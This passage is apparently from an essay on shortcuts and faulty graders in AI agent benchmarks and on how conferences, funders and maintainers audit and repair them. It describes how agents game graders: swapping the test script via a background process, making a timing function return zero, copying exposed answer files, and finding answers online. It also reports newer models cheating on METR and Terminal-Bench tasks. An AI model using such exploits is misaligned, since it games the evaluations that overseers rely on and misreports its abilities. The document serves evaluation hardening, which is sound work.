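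Auditors also tend to find the kind of error they look for. Wang and colleagues searched for ways to pass. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit from the same year that checked only fail verdicts, and found that graders for five computer-use benchmarks were wrong in 15.3% of the 150 sampled. We can't tell from these two audits which kind of error is more common. Im's study of τ²-bench checked both and estimated more false fails than false passes, but it covers only one benchmark.

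*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) suggests how false fails can persist without anyone intending them. The researchers built a set of tasks in which agents recreate old software, and found 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and 2 allowed wrong work to pass. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model.

Designers who trust their grader will take a failure as a sign that the model is weak and a low score as evidence that the benchmark is hard. They would publish the same false fails as designers who wanted low scores. Designers, like users, also have less reason to investigate a pass than a failure. The direction of the errors is therefore weak evidence on its own for the incentive argument.

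### How common the flaws are

Nobody knows what share of all benchmarks have serious shortcuts, because auditors mostly choose famous ones. Reuel and colleagues prioritized commonly used benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues took theirs from company announcements and award lists, and Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading companies use regularly, along with some of the newest coding tests.

The rate in other benchmarks could be higher or lower. Famous benchmarks have had more users to report faults, and some of their makers could afford expert reviewers. But many also have complicated environments that can allow more shortcuts. Bean and colleagues came closest to a representative sample, but they left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and they didn't run the graders.

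Attacking a random sample of benchmarks would settle the question, but the sample would have to be larger than those in these audits. Even if Wang and colleagues had chosen their ten benchmarks at random and broken nine, the true share of breakable benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

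## What conferences ask authors and reviewers to check

Independent reviewers decide whether a conference accepts a benchmark paper. If they routinely asked what a trivial agent scores, authors would have a good reason to find out. If the incentive argument is right, reviewers don't ask this, and the conference's rules direct their attention elsewhere. The NeurIPS rules are the best place to check, because the conference has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. Those rules can't explain every flaw in the audits, since τ-bench, for example, appeared at ICLR.

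### From a new track to a new name

NeurIPS created the Datasets and Benchmarks track to change researchers' incentives. In 2021, the track's founders complained that NeurIPS offered "not enough incentives" to publish on data and benchmarks (quoted in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). The track promised such work a place at a leading conference, and submissions rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In terms of the multitask model, the conference increased the reward for publishing a benchmark, but not necessarily the reward for searching it for shortcuts first.

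The organisers then made the track stricter:

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The track opens and encourages authors to attach documentation for their datasets |
| 2024 | The acceptance rate is 25.3%, close to the main track's 25.8%, as the organisers align the two |
| 2025 | Authors must submit their data and code, host datasets on lasting public sites and describe them in a standard format |
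| 2026 | The track becomes Evaluations & Datasets, hides authors' names by default and requires more information about each dataset's limits and biases |

The standard format, Croissant, records facts such as a dataset's licence and location in machine-readable form. After the 2025 round, NeurIPS listed five areas that still needed work, none of which was testing graders: Croissant metadata, the documentation of social impact, reviewers' expertise, ways to judge a dataset's influence, and the handling of very large files.

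The 2025 chairs seem not to have expected many faults of that kind. NeurIPS suggested that reviewers gave this track higher scores than the main one because dataset papers are less often "technically incorrect". That may be true of a collection of photographs, but 84% of the accepted papers that year introduced a dataset as part of a benchmark or other evaluation, and the audits show that graders can be badly wrong. Reviewers who expect few technical errors have less reason to run the code.

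The 2026 name change came with a broader aim. In the announcement, NeurIPS (2026) described evaluation as something that can be studied in its own right and "stress-tested, reproduced, audited, and improved".

### The 2026 rules for a new benchmark

In its guidelines for the renamed track, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. For a new benchmark, quality covers the design of the tasks, the choice of items and the evaluation setup. Clarity means that another team could rerun the benchmark from the paper. A significant benchmark fills a real gap or makes comparisons more reliable, and an original one might have a new kind of task. Reviewers also have to make several mandatory checks:

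- The paper doesn't reveal who wrote it.
- Code to reproduce the benchmark is available. NeurIPS calls this "strongly encouraged".
- If there is no code, the authors have a convincing explanation.
- Any new dataset has a valid Croissant file, with its limits, biases and intended use filled in. Reviewers can open the data without asking the authors, and have looked at an automated report on the file.

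None of these checks covers whether anyone has tried to pass the tasks without solving them. τ-bench could have met them all with the right documentation and still given a score of 38% to an agent that does nothing.

The rule on code is also unclear for agentic benchmarks. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires code if the main contribution is a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment, because reviewers have to inspect how it works. An agentic benchmark could fall under this rule or the weaker one for benchmark papers, depending on how it is classified. The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ also exempts benchmarks that consist only of an environment, with no new data, from the data-hosting rules. An elaborate environment can therefore face fewer mandatory checks than an image dataset, even though it gives an agent far more to exploit.

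Reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, so a team that describes a long search for shortcuts in a supplement to its nine-page paper can't count on them to read about it. The exemption doesn't cover this track's code and data, which NeurIPS doesn't count as supplementary.

Another rule might discourage authors from fixing shortcuts late. Authors can change a dataset freely until the deadline in May, but NeurIPS may remove it from the conference if a later change invalidates the reviews. This stops authors from swapping in data that reviewers never saw. But a team that finds a shortcut in July might wonder whether to wait until after publication to close it, if closing it would change the main results.

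Reviewers in this track also may not use language models or AI agents. NeurIPS says this is because submissions are confidential and the field is still working out good practice. The ban rules out a BenchJack audit, which depends on a coding agent. Read literally, it might also stop a reviewer from running τ-bench, where a language model simulates the customer, though the chairs presumably meant models that read papers and write reviews.

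Other conferences give reviewers more freedom to use language models. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report that ICLR lets reviewers use them if they disclose it, and that ICML put each reviewer under either a strict or a permissive policy. ICML enforced its policy by hiding instructions in the submitted PDFs for a language model to put particular phrases in a review. leimao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, describes one paper that ICML rejected because its author had broken the rules as a reviewer. A permissive policy might let a reviewer use an agent to search a benchmark for shortcuts, but it gives the reviewer no particular reason to do so.

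### Rules that reward an audit

Parts of the NeurIPS guidelines favour looking for shortcuts. NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors who are open about limitations should be "rewarded rather than punished". It also asks reviewers to check which claims a dataset supports and under what assumptions. A demanding reviewer could cite either passage to ask for a trivial agent's score. Authors can't know whether they will get such a reviewer, so the passages give them only a weak reason to run the test before submitting.

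The clearest encouragement to audit benchmarks is a separate type of paper, "Reproducibility, Auditing, and Stress-Testing of Evaluations". Such a paper can count as original for "exposing failure modes", and reviewers should value a negative result if the evidence is rigorous. Accepted audits appear in the same proceedings as new benchmarks, so an auditor can now earn the same publication as a benchmark's creators.

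But the call for papers describes this work as auditing and stress-testing "of prior evaluations", so researchers who find and fix flaws in their own draft benchmark don't get a separate paper for it. The incentive argument relies on this difference in credit, which the 2026 rules make explicit. The rules may also make authors more careful, because more outsiders now have a reason to look for their mistakes.

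When NeurIPS wrote the rules, Zhu and colleagues' checklist had already recommended running a trivial agent, and the chairs knew enough about stress-testing to give it a category. A lack of methods in the field therefore doesn't easily explain why they didn't ask for stress-testing in new benchmarks. They may have overlooked it, or thought that reviewers already had enough to do.

### How much time a reviewer has

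In 2025 the track had 1,995 submissions, 2,680 reviewers and 281 area chairs, who oversee the reviews. Assuming each paper got four reviews, the average reviewer handled about three papers.

Suppose a reviewer spends five hours on each paper, and that reading it, writing the review and discussing it take three of them. That leaves two hours for the benchmark itself. If it has 500 tasks, the reviewer has

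120 minutes ÷ 500 tasks = 0.24 minutes per task

or about 14 seconds. Even if the four reviewers divided the tasks among themselves, each task would get less than a minute. Nobody can check an answer key, a set of software tests and an environment that quickly.

In a NeurIPS survey, 11% of the reviewers who responded had judged datasets only from the papers, without opening the data. Only 155 reviewers responded, about 6% of the total, and people who answer surveys about reviewing are probably more conscientious than most, so the true share could well be higher. Lack of expertise is also a problem. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2025) describes being surprised to be put in charge of papers in this track, having last worked on datasets and benchmarks many years before.

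Still, time per task matters only for faults that someone has to find by reading tasks one at a time. You can run a trivial agent on all 500 without reading any of them. If reviewers ran it, most of their work would be installing the harness somewhere safe, since NeurIPS warns that nobody has vetted the submitted code and recommends running it in an isolated environment. The authors have already installed the harness, so it would make far more sense for them to run the agent and for reviewers to look for its score in the results. Reviewers' lack of time is a good reason not to make them audit every task, but conferences can still ask authors to report this score.

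### Whether authors do what the rules ask

A new rule would help only if authors followed it. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) compared how well researchers documented datasets in 232 papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS track and 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two journals that publish descriptions of datasets from many sciences. They used a language model to extract the information from each paper.

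| What the paper describes | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data apply | 65% | 8% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 58% | 12% |
| Plans for maintaining the data | 54% | 0.4% |
| The people who labelled the data | 2% | 4% |

NeurIPS encouraged authors to document their datasets using published templates, and 91% of the papers attached some documentation of this kind. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that submission guidelines strongly influence what authors write. But this influence seems limited, because hardly anyone in either group answered the templates' question about who labelled the data (last row).

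The comparison can't show how much of the difference the guidelines caused. Machine-learning researchers might have documented these things anyway, because the templates come from their own field. The study also recorded only whether a topic appeared, so a sentence of boilerplate could score as well as a careful analysis.

In the track's 2025 round, NeurIPS required the basic Croissant fields but only recommended an extension covering how people had collected the data and what biases it might have. Most accepted papers had the required fields, although 11.9% of the licences were missing at first, while few authors filled in the extension. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, then made a short version of the extension mandatory and gave authors an online editor for completing it.

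Authors mostly did what the conference required and skipped what it only recommended. This fits the incentive argument and suggests that they would run a mandatory test for shortcuts. The analogy is imperfect, because authors rarely have to rebuild a dataset after filling in a form about it, but they might have to if a trivial agent scored well on it.

### What conferences could change

The easiest reform would be to require a statement of which shortcuts the authors tried and how many tasks each one passed. Reviewers could then see work that is now invisible to them. But these statements could soon become boilerplate, since authors can write "we found no shortcuts" after a month of attacks or ten minutes' thought. NeurIPS already has to warn reviewers about placeholder text in metadata. Authors who searched hard and admitted a remaining flaw might also do worse in review than authors who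 barely looked.

Requiring authors to report the score of a specific trivial agent would partly answer this objection, because readers can rerun the agent. NeurIPS could add a question about this score to the checklist that authors already include with their papers, where answering "no" is usually not a reason for rejection. Reporting the score would have exposed τ-bench's flaw but not SWE-Lancer's, and authors might come to treat a low score as proof that a benchmark is sound.

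A more ambitious reform would ask reviewers to look for shortcuts in a few tasks. Datasets larger than 4 GB must already come with a small sample for inspection. The conference would need to choose the tasks at random, since authors could otherwise pick the safest ones. Ten tasks at 12 minutes each would take the two hours in the earlier estimate. A shortcut that worked on 38% of the tasks would affect at least one of the ten about 99% of the time, but one that worked on 5% would do so only 40% of the time. These figures are upper limits on how often reviewers would find the shortcut, because they could try a vulnerable task without noticing the weakness.

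Schaeffer and colleagues argue that peer reviewers are unpaid, that too few are qualified, and that proving a deep flaw usually takes longer than the few weeks available. Asking reviewers to attack software as well would make these problems worse, and at NeurIPS they would have to do it without AI tools. A small group of specialists could carry out the attacks instead, but somebody would have to recruit and probably pay them.

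Schaeffer and colleagues would rather leave peer review as it is and add a track for refutations and critiques. The large machine-learning conferences mostly leave authors to correct their own papers, whereas journals can print corrections or force a retraction. Critics also get little recognition. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned competing method, but reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field wouldn't value a paper about it. A critique in the online journal *Distill* received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

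Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss objections to a dedicated track for critiques. Conferences already accept important critiques and have given one an award. A dedicated track could attract petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of a method for resisting adversarial attacks, for example, found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers should demand strong evidence and a substantial target, and that the criticised authors should get a chance to respond.

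The first objection has become stronger for benchmarks since they wrote, because the renamed NeurIPS track now invites audits. NeurIPS also added a reproducibility track in 2026, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) lists the "stress-testing of evaluation benchmarks" as within scope. The organisers admit in *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field's emphasis on novelty doesn't easily reward such work. The reward is still smaller than for a new benchmark, because a journal has to accept the paper first and it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Only one of the 16 accepted papers listed in MLRC (2026) mentions benchmarks in its title. However, Schaeffer and two colleagues won one of the track's awards for a critique of a popular way to generate text, so criticism can now bring some prestige.

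A refutations track would affect authors before release mainly by making exposure more likely. In the earlier worked example, the chance of exposure had to reach 62.5% before a thorough search was worthwhile. Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to favour critiques of influential work, so auditors would probably concentrate on famous benchmarks, and most other authors would face little more risk of exposure than they do now.

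## Whether more effort and money would have found the flaws

Some shortcuts may survive because nobody has the resources to look for them. University groups often build benchmarks with a few people and little money, and unpaid reviewers can't do the search for them. If a lack of resources is the cause, the benchmarks with the most money and staff time should have the fewest shortcuts. There seems to be no systematic comparison of benchmarks by budget, but for a few well-funded or carefully checked ones, we know roughly what their makers spent, checked and missed.

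### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its developers released it in November 2025, partly because users had found faults in the first version. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, or about 267 hours in all. The developers also told an agent to cheat on every task and checked what it did, which makes this one of the few benchmarks whose developers looked for shortcuts before release. Merrill and Shaw (2025) report in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that several AI labs and data vendors ranked the tasks among the best they had seen.

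Six months later, the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe three kinds of fault, and some tasks had more than one:

| Fault | Tasks | Could a search before release have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagree | 16 | Yes |
| Outside software or websites changed | 12 | No, because the change came later |
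| The task allows too little time, memory or disk space | 8 | Mostly |

At least 16 of the 28 tasks had faults unrelated to later changes, so the original review missed problems in at least 18% of the benchmark. In one task, the grader failed any agent that changed even a single byte of a database file, but the instructions didn't mention this rule.

Most of the faults made the benchmark too hard. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upwards. The largest gains came from five tasks on which the grader had often rejected correct work. The ranking barely changed, and no agent moved more than three places.

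The search for shortcuts doesn't seem to have worked much better than the review. Zhong and colleagues later got models to pass 15% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by cheating, compared with 16% of all the tasks they tried in five benchmarks. We would expect a larger gap if the developers' search had removed most of the shortcuts. But the comparison is rough, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and the models used later to find shortcuts were stronger than those available in 2025. The developers also gave their agent only one attempt per task.

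In a separate audit, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task's tests, then checked the worst ones by hand and confirmed weak tests in ten tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent must find lost changes to a website and merge them back in. The finished files were already in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying the files without merging anything. The developers couldn't have run this audit while building the benchmark, because Claude Opus 4.5 came out later.

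Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports multiple cases of agents cheating, most often by finding solutions on the internet. Reading a task carefully would not reveal that somebody might later post its answer online. The maintainers now require a full record of every passing run and give zero to any run that used a loophole.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger project, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It offered $500,000 in prizes and drew on more than 1,000 experts. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, 13,000 questions went to expert review and 3,000 made the final set. The prizes alone come to about $167 per question in that set.

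That money rewarded people for writing questions, and checking the answers got less attention. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer in full. If they averaged five minutes, reviewing the 13,000 questions took about 1,080 hours. That is four times the total for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but each question got a thirty-sixth of the time spent on each Terminal-Bench task.

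In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that conflicted with published research. The benchmark's makers checked a similar set of questions themselves and revised their paper. They found that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of the questions, or 25% under a counting rule closer to FutureHouse's. A disagreement doesn't always mean the official answer is wrong, since experts can be wrong too.

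FutureHouse blamed the incentive used to build the benchmark. The makers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and Li and colleagues had warned that this tends to select questions with incorrect answer keys. A larger prize fund would have made the problem worse if it had attracted more questions without more checking.

FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set of the chemistry and biology questions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions HLE-Verified, another group's revision. These repairs deal with wrong answer keys, which mostly cause false fails. We can't learn from them whether the same budget would have been enough to find shortcuts, because the project spent little of it looking for them.

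### Other carefully checked benchmarks

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on competitive programming problems, and its makers include medallists from international contests. They criticised an earlier benchmark for weak tests that let incorrect programs pass. Many of their own problems came from Codeforces, a contest website where expert testers and thousands of contestants try to find inputs that make incorrect programs fail. The paper describes this process at length as a reason to trust the benchmark.

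But a critic found that the public release contained a different set of tests, and that some incorrect programs passed them. The official leaderboard may still use the Codeforces tests, but companies that run the benchmark themselves probably use the public ones. Other people had already done an expensive search at no cost to the benchmark's makers, and many users still didn't benefit from it.

ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, went through several rounds of review by its makers and nine subject experts. Tu and colleagues then used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's makers confirmed them all. In one task, the instructions named one data file, but the reference solution opened another. In a second, the instructions specified chemical formulas in a standard notation, but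 the grader checked for drug names.

Spotting either mismatch takes no scientific expertise. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a solution assume its details are obvious and stop noticing what the instructions leave out. If so, paying the same experts for more hours would help less than paying someone who has never seen the solution.

CVE-Bench, the test of breaking into websites, won a prize in a safety benchmark competition before its makers found its flaws. They repaired it using a checklist and some trial runs. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept succeeding at a task that required building a malicious web server. They inspected its runs and found the direct route to the forbidden server.

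The server now accepts traffic only from the website under attack, which affected three tasks. In nine tasks, an attacker must now extract data from a particular database column. Previously, a query only had to contain the word SLEEP. Success rates fell by up to 10% after the first change and up to 32.5% after the second. Further repairs covered two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one that had let attackers open the administrator's page without a password.

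The useful clue in CVE-Bench was that a weak agent did well on a hard task. Anyone who runs models on a new benchmark can look for similar results at little extra cost, but only if they are as suspicious of passes as of failures.

### Flaws in the harness and flaws in single tasks

How much work a search takes depends heavily on whether it examines the shared harness or individual tasks. KernelBench, for example, times every program with the same function, so a way to tamper with that function works on every task. Zhong and colleagues describe how an agent can replace it with one that always returns zero, which makes the agent's program look infinitely fast. But the misplaced files in Terminal-Bench's website task expose only that task, and an auditor who finds them still has to check the other 88.

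BenchJack's findings mostly split the same way. Buchanan and colleagues found something similar when they tested their auditing method on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the 34 tasks.

A repair to shared code also protects the other tasks that use it. Zhong and colleagues had models attack and patch 100 KernelBench tasks, and shared the patches between tasks. All the defences in the final grader for the first task, matrix multiplication, came from 13 other tasks. The repairs reduced the success rate of attacks by a strong model that had read descriptions of known exploits from 62% to zero.

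Some harness flaws are hard to fix even when finding them takes little money or effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks, the same method reduced the success rate of known exploits only from 50% to 39%. In the most effective exploit, the agent leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to arrive and replaces it with one that reports a pass. This worked 87% of the time before the patches and 73% of the time after them. The exploit is possible because the tests run in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the agent. Terminal-Bench 3.0 changes this design by copying the agent's finished files to a separate container for grading, which a patch to a single task could not have done.

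### The cost of looking

For a benchmark with n tasks, the time a search takes is roughly

hours = h + n × t

where h is the time spent on the harness and t is the time spent on each task. A first search can leave out the second part. The designers run a trivial agent on every task, try to overwrite the tests, and check whether an agent can write its own score. Suppose this takes eight hours. It takes about the same time for 50 tasks as for 500, apart from the computer time. Reviewing 500 tasks at Terminal-Bench 2.0's rate of three hours each adds another 1,500 hours.

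In the earlier worked example, leaving a shortcut in place lost the authors an average of 40 hours. If the repair is easy, an eight-hour search is therefore worthwhile for them when it has more than a 20% chance of finding a shortcut. BenchJack broke nine of ten popular benchmarks almost completely, so the chance could well be higher than 20% for agentic benchmarks. A person without BenchJack would find less in eight hours, but the silent agent in τ-bench and the overwritable tests in SWE-Lancer are both the kind of flaw they would be looking for.

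Automated audits have made checking individual tasks much cheaper. Tu and colleagues paid less than $15 to have five models examine 50 complex biology tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built a similar program called Auto Benchmark Audit and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026). Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model fees for repeated attacks and repairs.

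| Type of search | Reported cost | Cost for 500 tasks at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five models read each task | Under $15 for 50 tasks | Under $150 |
| Models attack and patch the graders | About $5,000 for 177 tasks | About $14,000 |
| People review each task | 3 hours per task | 1,500 hours |

The rate in the second row is only a rough guide, because it includes experiments that a benchmark's makers wouldn't need and leaves out the cost of the graphics chips that KernelBench requires.

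The human review of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks would cost about $27,000 at an illustrative wage of $100 an hour. Five models could read the same tasks for less than $30 at the rate in the first row.

The programs are cheaper partly because a person who knows the benchmark still has to throw out their false alarms. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. At least 58% of its reports matched one of those problems, and some of the others turned out to be real too. Buchanan and colleagues' method was about as accurate on the same benchmark, since 57% of the tasks it flagged ended up among the 28 repairs.

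Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report serious problems in 25.7% of the tasks they audited. At that rate, an audit of a 500-task benchmark would flag about 129 tasks. If each takes an hour to check, the checking would take 129 hours, less than a tenth of the time for a full human review, but the audit would miss perhaps a third of the problems. Those 129 hours are close to the 150 assumed for a thorough search in the earlier example, so even with cheap models, a search still takes benchmark authors a lot of time.

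These programs are also better at finding contradictions than shortcuts. They check whether the instructions, tests and reference solution agree. They can flag a test as too lenient, but somebody still has to attack the grader to learn whether an agent could exploit it.

Some problems would remain regardless of effort and money. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result is identical to simply deleting the file, so no grader there can distinguish the two. Stricter graders can also reject good work. After Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, one model's success rate on honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%.

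### Paying people to break tasks

A bounty pays only when somebody finds a flaw. The Codeforces "hack" feature works this way, with contest points instead of money. A contestant who thinks a rival's program is wrong can submit an input that should break it. In ordinary rounds, a successful hack earns 100 points. A failed one loses 50, which discourages random guessing. Codeforces adds each successful input to the problem's permanent tests, so they will catch later programs that fail on the same input.

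Codeforces can do this because it has thousands of competitors and a reference program that settles each dispute at once. Agentic benchmarks have fewer participants, and deciding whether an agent really solved a task can require an expert. The feature also finds only false passes, so a contestant whose correct program failed would have to complain to the organisers.

Cash bounties for finding shortcuts in AI benchmarks seem to be rare. Humanity's Last Exam ran a bug bounty after its release, asking people to report wrong answers and faulty questions, and later settled on a final set of 2,500 questions. FutureHouse published its audit a few months after that, so the bounty had left many disputed answers in place. People may have preferred to report errors in the few questions they could check quickly.

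Terminal-Bench has made attacks a routine part of reviewing tasks. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes an automated "please hack" run, in which an agent tries to cheat on each proposed task before reviewers accept it. The run needs no bounty and catches flaws while the task's author is still working on it. It finds only the flaws that the attacking agent is skilled enough to exploit, so a task that passes today may fail against next year's model.

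Grants usually pay for building benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended $1.7 million over two years for a benchmark of scientific research skills (*Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark*). A smaller Open Philanthropy grant of $517,693 supports a test of data-science agents (*Cambridge in America Data Science Benchmark*). An automated audit of 500 tasks would cost less than 0.1% of the smaller grant. Projects of this size can afford a first search for shortcuts, and a funder could require one without noticeably raising the budget.

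Support for upkeep has started to appear. Chen, in *Closing the evaluation gap in agentic AI*, describes a $3 million programme that the data company Snorkel AI runs for open benchmarks. Open Source For You reports that the $3 million is the estimated value of data services, computing credits and engineering help, and that no cash is transferred. Snorkel AI lists the 28 repaired Terminal-Bench tasks among the programme's first results, although much of the work came from elsewhere. According to the Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement, many fixes began as user reports, and work by the AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of the fixes.

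The maintainers have since repaired another 19 tasks and removed 8 in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and others pay for running models on its leaderboard, so companies ranked there help to fund it. The grants give these companies no direct control over the tasks, but maintainers who depend on such grants have a reason to keep their sponsors happy.

### Benchmarks built by companies

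Benchmarks from companies don't appear to have fewer shortcuts than academic ones, which suggests that the race to publish papers isn't the main cause. OpenAI built SWE-Lancer, whose tests can be overwritten, and Sierra built τ-bench. Three of the benchmarks that BenchJack broke also came from companies: MLE-bench from OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro from Scale AI and FrontierSWE from Proximal Labs.

Wang and colleagues found the same kinds of flaw in these three as in university benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE, the agent shared an environment with the grader, as in Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, and the grader used results that the agent could change, as in OSWorld. In MLE-bench, the agent could access the answers, as in WebArena.

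FrontierSWE is the clearest of these cases. Proximal Labs published it on its own website, and it has only 17 tasks. A team could spend a full working day trying to cheat on each task and finish in less than a month. Because the flaw was in the harness, the team might have found it on the first day.

Companies and universities overlap more than this comparison suggests. Company researchers also publish papers, and the τ-bench paper appeared at a leading conference. They also copy academic designs. For example, SWE-bench Pro follows the general approach of SWE-bench, which came from a university, and can inherit its weaknesses. The five company benchmarks show that the problem also occurs outside academia, but none of them were chosen at random, so they can't establish that companies do as badly as universities on average.

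Defenders of the incentive argument can reply that companies want publicity. A popular benchmark advertises its maker's expertise, and a hard one attracts attention when leading models fail it. Companies that sell tasks also have customers waiting, and Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, describes growing market pressure to deliver them quickly, often without a thorough attempt to break their graders. Turing's *Introducing Terminal-Bench 3.0* partly supports this by saying that validating a task costs more than building it, though Turing sells that validation and so has an interest in the claim.

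Buyers have the same difficulty as peer reviewers. They can count the tasks and see the delivery date, but they can't easily tell whether anyone searched for shortcuts. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that sellers will neglect the search for the same reason as academics, even if citations and conference deadlines don't matter to them.

This reply preserves the incentive argument but no longer limits it to academic benchmarks. It also makes the argument harder to test, because almost every organisation that releases a benchmark wants people to notice it. A better test would be an organisation that is harmed when its own scores are wrong. METR comes fairly close, since it uses its tasks to judge how dangerous new models might be and gains little from making the tasks look hard. It had tried to make them difficult to cheat on, but newer models still found ways to cheat.

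## How repair after release has worked: the SWE-bench family

SWE-bench is the benchmark that users were most likely to repair. Its tasks and tests are public, AI companies quoted its scores for years when they launched models, and OpenAI has paid for three rounds of expert review of the benchmark and its successors. Its history since 2023 is therefore about as fair a test as there could be of the case for releasing benchmarks early.

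### How a merged fix becomes a task

Open-source projects keep a record of every bug report and of the code change that resolved it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

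An agent receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix. It can't see the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

Using the projects' own tests as graders takes little work, because the developers had already written them. But they wrote each test to check one known fix. A test can call a function by the name the developer chose, or require the exact wording of a warning message, so a fix that uses a different name or wording will fail even if it resolves the bug. The 2023 paper promotes the agent's "creative freedom" to solve a task in its own way, but such tests take that freedom away. Tests can also check too little. In 60% of the tasks, only one test covered the fix itself.

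The best model on SWE-bench in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. With scores that low, it hardly mattered how many of the unsolved tasks were unfair.

Unstated details can make an agent fail much more often. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied SWE-Milestone, a later benchmark of similar construction, and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or file path the agent was never told and couldn't infer. Units of code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without it. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents much the same, as the defenders of early release would expect.

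### Three reviewers per task

The first large repair came ten months after release. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) credits Tao Lin with pointing out many of the faults. These mattered to OpenAI because it was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model is becoming dangerous, and unfair tests could make a model look less capable than it was.

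OpenAI hired 93 developers to examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each one. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the description in 38.3%. OpenAI removed any task to which at least one reviewer had a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of them. One of the worst tasks involved a setting that the scikit-learn library ignored. To pass, an agent's code had to issue a warning that wasn't mentioned in the description, in the exact words that the project's developers had chosen after a discussion the agent couldn't read.

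About 539 tasks were left, and OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

The reviewers for SWE-bench Verified rated, on a scale, whether each task's description was too vague and whether its tests rejected valid solutions. Both faults cause valid solutions to fail. Reviewers who noticed that the tests were easy to game had to say so in a free-text box. The repair was therefore aimed mostly at valid solutions being marked wrong, and it isn't surprising that UTBoost later found 26 tasks in Verified whose tests let wrong fixes through.

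### Eighteen months later

Verified became the standard coding score for new models. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain checked 40 of the tasks that five leading agents had all failed, and judged 14 faulty. From this they estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark and called it relatively low, partly because three people had already reviewed every task.

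OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified when progress slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

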